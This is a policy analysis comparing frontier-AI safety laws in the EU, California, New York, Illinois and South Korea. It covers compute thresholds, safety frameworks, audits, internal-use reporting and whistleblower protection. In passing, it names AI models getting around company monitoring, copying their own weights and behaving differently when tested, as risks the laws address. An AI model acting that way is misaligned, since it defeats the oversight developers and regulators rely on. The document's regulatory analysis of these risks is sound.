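The study leaves out defense and national security, where many AI laws have exemptions and governments often don't publish their rules. This is a large omission in a comparison of security threats, because it excludes any secret arrangements for protecting models from foreign spies. The EU is the only jurisdiction with economy-wide binding law in all four categories, but those categories come partly from the EU AI Act, as the study acknowledges, along with OECD and G7 documents. A framework built from Chinese law might have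 included a category for registering models with the state, and the EU would have done worse on it.

### Measuring how much a document discusses a risk

MIT's AI Risk Initiative has covered many more documents in less legal detail. Its governance mapping project used a language model to score more than 1,000 laws, standards and other texts from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each document gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of 24 types of risk, called subdomains. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means it sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

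*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) lists the seven domains that contain the 24 subdomains. Three of the domains roughly match particular threats: "privacy and security" matches attacks on AI systems, "malicious actors" matches misuse, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" matches loss of control. The mapping is therefore useful for finding documents about a particular threat. But it doesn't record who has to do what, and a bill that never passed can score a 3.

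Hung and colleagues applied the scores to 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. For each risk, they measured breadth, the share of all documents that mention it, and depth, the share of the documents mentioning it that score a 3. For example, if 200 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 60 of those 200 scored a 3, breadth would be 29 percent and depth 30 percent. System security and robustness got more attention than most other risks, while few documents addressed the risks of interactions among many AI agents. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored a 3.

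The team then compared this attention with ratings from 272 experts, who had judged how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The simpler of two measures is:

divergence = (expert rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents on the risk that mention the sector

With a rating of 4 and a share of 20 percent, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The other measure replaces the share with the square root of share × adjusted depth, where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. If depth is 30 percent, adjusted depth is 0.37, the square root is about 0.27 and the divergence falls to 0.48. Accounting for depth makes the gap look smaller, even though 70 percent of the documents that mention the sector and the risk have little detail. Hung and colleagues intend the results only as a relative ranking of sectors, so the sizes of the gaps should be used only to compare sectors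 with each other.

Finance and healthcare get little attention relative to how vulnerable the experts think they are. General laws that also apply to AI may still protect them, but AGORA mostly excludes those laws. A law against computer intrusion, for instance, would cover a thief who breaks into a company's network to copy model weights, but would normally be missing from AGORA. The 684 documents also include both enacted and proposed texts, so the scores measure what federal officials and legislators write about rather than what the law requires.

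### How coding goes wrong

Coders can easily mistake a mention of a practice for a duty to carry it out when reading the new state laws. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it handles "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks. A coder searching for audits could record this as a duty to hire an outside assessor. But the developer only has to describe its approach and later state in its transparency reports "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", even if none were. If the developer promises outside assessment in its framework, it has to keep that promise. A duty recorded by mistake usually has no auditor, deadline or subject for the audit. Schwab's team guarded against this mistake by excluding audit rules that don't specify what the audit examines.

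The mistake of coding a superseded bill is harder to notice, because the old text is also an official document. New York's RAISE Act passed both houses on June 12, 2025, but did not reach Governor Hochul until December 9, according to the legislative tracker Open States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul complained in a memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul therefore signed the June text, and the agreed changes became law only with the March amendment.

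The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) has the earlier text, which differs from the current one on nearly everything a coder would record:

| Matter | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | More than $100 million spent on compute to train frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
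| Section 1421(2) | Ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly review of the safety framework |
| Who reports incidents | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| When theft of weights is reportable | When it is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | When it results in death or bodily injury |
| Recipient of reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
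| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both versions of New York's RAISE Act number the article 44-B and start at section 1420, so a citation that looks right can lead to the wrong rule. A coder working from the old text would record a ban on dangerous deployments that New York no longer has. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the changes to the revenue test and to the penalties, which fell by 90 percent.

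Secondary sources can mislead by describing an earlier version of a law or by treating agreed changes as already made. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarizes the June 2025 bill, including a duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk. The current text has no separate duty of that kind. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, which reported on the December signing, gave the $500 million revenue test as part of the law. That test was still only an agreed change, and the signed text used spending on compute instead.

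Counting from the governor's signature, the original version's start date was March 19, 2026, eight days before the amendment that postponed it, so it would also be wrong to write that this version never took effect. The best way to avoid all these errors is to record the bill number, version and effective date with every provision.

The number of provisions a country has is a poor measure of what its laws require developers to do. Australia has 45 provisions in Schwab and colleagues' dataset, the United Kingdom has 44, and South Korea has 16. Yet Korea has binding duties that reach the developers of powerful models, and none of the UK's binding provisions does. Even counting only binding provisions puts the UK ahead, with twelve to Korea's eight, though the UK's twelve all come from two laws on online safety and on crime and policing. Totals also depend on drafting style. When each section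 makes one record, a duty spread over five short sections counts five times as much as the same duty in a single long section.

Translation errors can change whether a law imposes a duty and on whom. Schwab's team didn't know Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean well enough to code texts in those languages directly, so they had one AI model translate each text and another translate it back, and people reviewed any important differences. About one record in six came from translated text.

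Translating back doesn't catch every error. Korea's law puts duties on "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and companies that use AI in their services. Suppose one model translated the Korean term as "AI providers" and the other translated that back into the original term. The two Korean texts would match, but a coder reading the English would record a duty on developers alone. A Korean lawyer comparing the coding sheet with the statute would be much more likely to catch the error.

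## Working out which models and companies are covered

A law's duties apply to a company only if its model, and sometimes the company itself, meets the law's coverage tests. The EU, three US states and South Korea, but not China, built these tests around training compute. Their thresholds and exceptions differ, so the same model can face strict rules in Europe and none in California.

### The EU's tests

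The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but the definition includes no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative one, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but isn't general-purpose, and a smaller model with unusually broad abilities can be. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

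The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 operations because that is typical for training a model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its own eight examples show that parameter count and training operations are only loosely linked. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, took 7.5 × 10^22 operations and falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 and is above it.

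The stricter tier covers systemic-risk models. Its legal test is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Commission's copy of *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing capacity before a large training run, so the guidelines call for an estimate before the run starts, and notification can come before the model exists.

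A company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the tier, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also mentions the number of users and access to tools. A company's duties begin when its model crosses the threshold or, if the Commission designates the model, when the company learns of the decision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities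 for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had made further rules on the designation criteria a low priority. It can still designate models under the existing annex, but companies near the threshold have less guidance on what to expect.

### The state and South Korean tests

California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

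AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines the two kinds of developer separately and gives them different duties. For example, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, while only large ones must publish a safety framework. CSIS merges the tiers and describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers have at least $500 million in revenue. A smaller frontier developer that relied on this description would wrongly conclude that it had no duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* distinguishes the tiers but states that New York's law requires all frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law requires those summaries only from large frontier developers.

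New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law has no such limit on location. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the limit could help New York's law survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a similar limit in Illinois, but the legislature applied it only to the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the leading developers have users in all three states.

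South Korea's AI Framework Act also relies on training compute but leaves the threshold to a government decree. The decree, which took effect with the Act in January 2026, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. It also added conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights, so a model above the threshold isn't automatically subject to the safety duties. Separate tests based on revenue and user numbers determine whether a foreign company must designate a representative in Korea.

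### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in the main training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

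The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, N is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token.

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
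|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, below the systemic-risk threshold | Not a frontier model |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

Using the wrong parameter count can put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose the first model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active. Someone who used the total would get 6.0 × 10^25 operations and wrongly conclude that the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk.

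Companies can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each one ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One example in the guidelines is a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved half that speed, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

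The EU total also includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including samples the company discarded. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate models that grade a model's answers. State law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) but doesn't mention generated data, so the same model could have different totals under EU and California law.

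The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The state laws give no margin of error and no method of calculation.

### How revenue and designation change the answers

In the three states, a developer's revenue matters only if its model is above 10^26 training operations. The 400-billion model is below that threshold, so their laws don't cover it even if its developer earns $100 billion a year. The developer of the 1-trillion model would be a frontier developer with $200 million in annual revenue and a large frontier developer with $600 million.

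Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory with $50 million in revenue is large if its parent company earns $10 billion. Money from investors doesn't count, so a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing could train the most powerful model in the world and stay in the lower tier, unless it has an affiliate with enough revenue. The test uses the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue grows from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become large until January 2028, and by then it may have released several models.

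The EU's tiers have no revenue test. Designation could move the 37-billion model into the systemic-risk tier, for example if its capabilities matched those of much larger models, and a successful rebuttal could move the 400-billion model out. Neither decision would affect the model's status in the three states, where no official has a comparable power.

### How many models the tests cover

According to CSIS, the research organization Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It listed about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, the EU would presume systemic risk for about eighteen models, while the state thresholds would cover three. Many more models fall in the EU's lower tier. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at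 least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

These counts include only models whose compute outsiders can estimate. The three above 10^26 don't include Mythos, although Anthropic had restricted its release a month earlier because of its hacking ability. Anthropic may have trained it with less compute, but more likely Epoch AI didn't have enough information for an estimate. The state laws apply to the compute a company actually used, whether or not anyone outside knows the figure, so the counts don't support CSIS's conclusion that in practice the laws would cover only those three models and their two developers.

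All three known models also came out before August 2, 2025. The EU's transitional rules give providers of models already on the market by that date until August 2, 2027, to comply. Even if these older models are above every threshold, their providers would not have to meet the EU's duties until then.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also puts the number of models above 10^26 at a handful. It cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Official lists should eventually give better figures. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection. New York and Illinois will have to publish the names of large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, but not the names of their models.

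### Where training compute misleads

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, can transfer much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. Suppose the 1-trillion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a 37-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes another 2.2 × 10^23. The EU guidelines count both amounts but leave out the compute that trained the larger model, so the smaller model's total is about 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. The total is less clear when a company distills its own model, because the guidelines also treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life.

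New York's original RAISE Act tried to close this gap. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. Legislators removed the clause in the March 2026 amendment. CSIS thinks naming distillation might not have helped for long, because developers could find other ways to build small but powerful models.

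Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it can continue after release. The EU and the states all count it, so a model released at 9 × 10^25 operations and then improved with another 2 × 10^25 crosses the state threshold after customers already have it. Outsiders may not notice, because the formula based on parameters and training text doesn't capture this later training.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. The rule therefore exempts thousands of ordinary businesses that adapt models for their own purposes, but also anyone who uses little compute to make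 a model more dangerous. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude people who make small modifications too. The wording isn't entirely clear, because the total for a modified model includes the original training run.

None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks, except that the EU counts compute used to generate training data. A model often does better on hard problems if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. An attacker who runs a model on one target for a week may therefore get results that the model's developer never saw in short tests, even though the training compute is the same.

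Compute also doesn't indicate who can get hold of a model. A company can monitor customers who use a model on its servers and cut them off, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The 37-billion model with open weights could be more useful to a criminal than the 1-trillion model behind good safeguards. The EU exempts some free, open-source models from documentation duties unless they enter the systemic-risk tier. The state definitions treat open and closed models alike.

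### The case for compute and the alternatives

Compute's main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and a regulator with access to the company's records can check it. A regulator that waited for test results would learn which models needed precautions only after they existed, when someone might already have stolen them.

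A high threshold also spares small firms. If a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at half that speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $110 million, which few start-ups can pay. This protection weakens as chips improve and compute gets cheaper.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the opposing argument, that small models can be dangerous too, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection also applies to SB 53, and the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require more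 legislation.

Better training methods make the problem worse. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes 1.25 × 10^25, far below the state threshold.

Testing capabilities directly would come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but it happens late and costs more, and models can behave differently when they detect a test. The EU's version also compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects the required level to rise over time. A model could therefore drop out of the legal definition because its competitors had improved, even if it was no safer than before. An absolute test, such as whether a model can give a novice expert-level help with a pathogen, would avoid this, but people would have to agree on the test and keep it secret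 enough to be useful.

Company size is much easier to check, because accountants already measure revenue. But it indicates very little about how dangerous a company's model is, only whether the company can afford to comply. Spending on compute is a better indicator of risk. New York's original law used it, and a pending bill in Michigan would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer had also spent more than $100 million on models in the past 12 months. The lower figure seems aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1. But spending tests depend on chip prices and accounting, and a company that owns its chips can report a different cost from one that rents them.

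In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied a model's reach as another possible criterion for the EU. Reach may be a good guide to the risk of mass manipulation, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which needs only one user. Nobody can measure a model's reach before its release.

Designation can cover a dangerous model that every fixed test misses. But it requires officials who understand the models, can get information about them and are willing to defend their decisions in court. Companies also can't be sure in advance whether they will be covered. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but the final law left this out.

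For security threats, the EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation by the Commission looks better than a threshold alone. The threshold creates a presumption that covers the largest models early and automatically, and the Commission can designate a distilled or unusually efficient model that falls below it. The advantage depends on the Commission being willing to designate models quickly, because a company has no systemic-risk duties for a designated model until it receives the decision.

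The thresholds will need regular changes. The Commission can amend the EU's through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change them.

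## Comparing duties before release and during internal use

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It starts training in February 2028, lets its own staff use the model from June and releases it worldwide in October. The example is set in 2028 because Illinois's framework and audit duties start that January, and it assumes that no law changes before then. The company is a large frontier developer in all three states, and the EU presumes that its model poses systemic risk. The model also exceeds South Korea's compute threshold, and we assume it meets the Korean decree's other conditions.

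| | During training | During internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment and mitigation begin | Risk assessment and mitigation continue | Model evaluation and technical documentation; under the Code, a report on the model to the AI Office |
| California | Published safety framework | Summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services | Published transparency report |
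| New York | Disclosure statement; published safety framework | Summaries to the office within the Department of Financial Services | Published transparency report |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement; published safety framework; yearly audit | Summaries to the Emergency Management Agency | Published transparency report with machine-readable summaries |
| South Korea | Risk assessment and mitigation; incident monitoring; results to the Ministry of Science and ICT | The same duties continue | Notice to users that the service uses generative AI |

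None of the five makes the company wait for a regulator's permission to release the model.

### What the company files and publishes

A large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, so this duty can apply before training starts. The developer must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people. Neither statute requires information about the model itself, though the state offices can request more information.

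The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, and New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word. The topics include the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations, the security of unreleased weights, and how the developer decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must publish and follow the framework, and must review it at least once a year.

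The company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Suppose tests in September show that the model exceeds the company's own limit for biological risk. The company could apparently raise the limit, release the model on October 1 and publish the new framework on October 20. The ban on misleading statements might prohibit this if the company left the old framework on its website until then. But none of the three statutes requires the company to publish a change before relying on it.

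At release, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far it involved outside evaluators. It can publish all this at the moment of release, which would leave outsiders no time to object beforehand.

A limited release to outsiders normally counts as well. CSIS describes how Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited set of vetted organizations. A release like that would require a transparency report for any model above the threshold, unless the organizations received the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

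The EU's stricter tier requires companies to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The EU also requires technical documentation and a copyright policy for general-purpose models in both tiers. South Korea's Framework Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

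### Which risks developers have to consider

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same way. Their statutes require both a level of harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage) and one of three kinds of conduct (help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or evading control). The Future of Privacy Forum lists the harm threshold alongside the three kinds of conduct, as though any one of the four were enough.

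The harm also has to come from a single incident. If a model acting alone defrauded 1,000 companies of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might see 1,000 separate incidents. Losses in share value don't count. Harm from lawful federal government activities doesn't count either, including legal military uses of a model.

Another exclusion covers information that is publicly available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". This is sensible for a model that repeats a textbook, but harder to apply to one that combines facts from fifty papers and tells a novice why an experiment failed. A developer could argue that this isn't a catastrophic risk because each fact is public, even though the advice itself isn't.

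The EU's definition of systemic risk covers significant harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. CSIS notes that the Code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights to the dangers the US laws address. A developer preparing a model that could run thousands of fake political accounts would therefore have to assess that risk for Europe, but not for California.

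For security threats, the Code's treatment of hacking matters more than the extra categories. The Code covers models that make large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier for human attackers, while the state definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore leave human-directed hacking out of its framework and still satisfy the state laws, even though helping human attackers may be the more common danger. South Korea's Act refers to risks in general and doesn't name weapons, hacking or loss of control. It may cover all three, but it gives developers less guidance on what to test.

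### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough

California and New York require developers to state their methods and follow them. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models and mitigate the risks, and the Commission can judge whether they have done so adequately.

Suppose a company's framework requires strict safeguards if a model at least doubles the share of novices who can complete a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. In a trial, the share rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. The model is below the limit, so the company releases it with light safeguards. In California, the company has done what the law requires. The attorney general can sue if it publishes no framework, lies about the risk or breaks its own rules, but not for setting the limit recklessly high. In the EU, the European Commission could decide that an 80 percent increase is a systemic risk and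 require better safeguards. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, in the end, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how some of these proceedings work.

South Korea is closer to the EU on this point because the ministry can investigate a suspected breach of the duty to reduce risks and order the company to correct it.

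There is a good argument for leaving the methods to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, points out that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that policies made too early can entrench mistakes. The report sees the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. It describes California as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government verifies their claims.

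The statute relies more on trusting companies than on checking what they report. It doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test models or inspect a company's records. Companies can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They have to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the statute doesn't expressly let officials see them. The attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or on someone inside the company.

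The state approach also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer can be penalized for breaking a commitment to stop training at a precise capability level, but it can hardly break a commitment to "consider appropriate measures". New York's law partly addresses this by requiring a framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", while California's requires only a description. New York's new office can also write regulations and consider extra reporting or publication requirements, which could make frameworks more specific. However, the relevant section doesn't clearly allow the office to set safety limits itself.

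The EU's rules look better if the regulator is competent. But the Commission has to show that a company's judgment about a new technology was wrong, and the company will usually have better data. CSIS describes the Act's four duties as broadly worded, without specific compliance measures. The company and the Commission could disagree for months about what counts as adequate mitigation while customers use the model.

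### The legal status of the EU Code

The voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for systemic-risk models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a reference article, regulators will assume that a company following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements.

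The EU AI Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonized standard, but only following such a standard gives them a formal presumption of conformity. A company that follows neither has to show that its own methods are adequate, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* explains. A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore has the same legal duties but has to do more work to prove that it meets them.

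The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July, removed from *Article 56* the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Approval might have extended the Code's force beyond the companies that signed it. The Art of Service's page still describes this power, so a company relying on that page would expect an approval that is no longer possible.

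The amendment also made the Commission responsible for assessing the Code, a job previously given to the AI Office and the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission must publish its assessment and take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. A later paragraph still refers to the AI Office's assessment, apparently an oversight. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

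The Commission can still make binding rules if the Code proves inadequate, which gives signatories a reason to keep the Code credible. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The extensions Cooley describes apply to high-risk AI systems.

### What outside assessors check

Illinois requires an outside audit, the EU Code usually requires an outside evaluation, and California and New York require only disclosure. Illinois's auditors do a different job from the Code's evaluators, so its rule is not necessarily stricter than the Code's.

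Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and assesses the developer's internal controls. To keep the audit independent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but the company can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

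The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to say whether the company's limits make sense. In the virus example, the auditor would confirm that the company had set its limit at a doubling, measured an 80 percent increase and acted accordingly, so the company would pass. The company could also release the model in October, before its first audit was finished, because the release doesn't depend on the audit.

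Audits are still useful because they can catch a company that publishes good rules and ignores them, which is the breach a regulator is least likely to notice by reading documents. But Illinois officials may learn less from the audits than the auditors do. The company sends them a redacted report, and the law also allows redactions when they ask for access.

Under the EU Code, an outside evaluator tests the model. CSIS reports that a company can skip this evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find adequate experts. The first exception should rarely help the developer of the world's most capable model, since no comparable model exists. The second could be important, because few people can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and some of them already work for the developers.

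Industry objected that the Code went beyond the Act, which doesn't require outside evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The California legislature added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped an early version of the requirement.

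CSIS discusses the Illinois audit under third-party model evaluations, which blurs the distinction between checking a company's compliance and testing its model. It also warns that outside evaluators could face penalties under the Illinois and Michigan bills, but the penalty section of the Illinois law as enacted names only large frontier developers, so an auditor who does a bad job faces no penalty under that section.

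### Internal use

From June to October 2028, only the company's staff can use the model. They might use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor, and it could already get around the company's monitoring or copy its own weights.

All three states require a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They also require it to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The wording is weak, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. But a company that commits to assessments in its framework has to carry them out. In California, the company can choose the alternative schedule itself and inform the state, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

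On the normal schedule, California might receive its first summary in September, three months after the staff started using the model. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. This exemption is reasonable because the summaries may describe security weaknesses, but it means only a few officials can notice if a summary is poor.

The EU's duties can begin during training, but they depend on a connection to the European market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule that the Act applies to providers placing general-purpose models on the market in the EU, as the company in the example plans to do. If the company only ever used the model for its own research, it could probably avoid the EU's duties, but California would still expect summaries. South Korea's Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so it might not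 cover such a model either.

This is one of the few areas where the state laws look stronger than the EU's, and it may become important. Singer and colleagues warn that California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, and a company could automate its research without releasing anything. None of the state laws limits what a model may do inside the company. They give officials a quarterly summary and, in an emergency, an incident report.

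### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company is breaking its framework during internal use. California protects "covered employees" who report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

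The definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data center engineer who saw somebody copying model weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The failed bill SB 1047 would also have covered contractors.

Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and report to directors quarterly. California's statute already has these duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations" among the distinctive features of Illinois's law. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the authorities an employee can contact. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law also amends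 the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosures of violations.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. CSIS reports that an early version had one and calls its removal a missed opportunity. But New York's general labor law already protects workers who report violations of law or dangers to public safety, so employees there mainly lack the anonymous channel and the regular updates.

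The EU relies on its whistleblowing directive, which covers contractors and isn't limited to safety staff. CSIS considers it quite strict, although the Code only gives examples of a healthy risk culture. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so a worker who thinks a model is dangerous but can't say which rule the company has broken is better protected in California.

### Convergence, or codified habit

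CSIS sees convergence in the duties that all nine frameworks in its comparison share, from publishing a safety framework to mitigating risks. It attributes this to the same companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part in several sets of negotiations, rather than to other governments simply copying the EU. For example, Bengio supported SB 1047 before working on the EU Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53.

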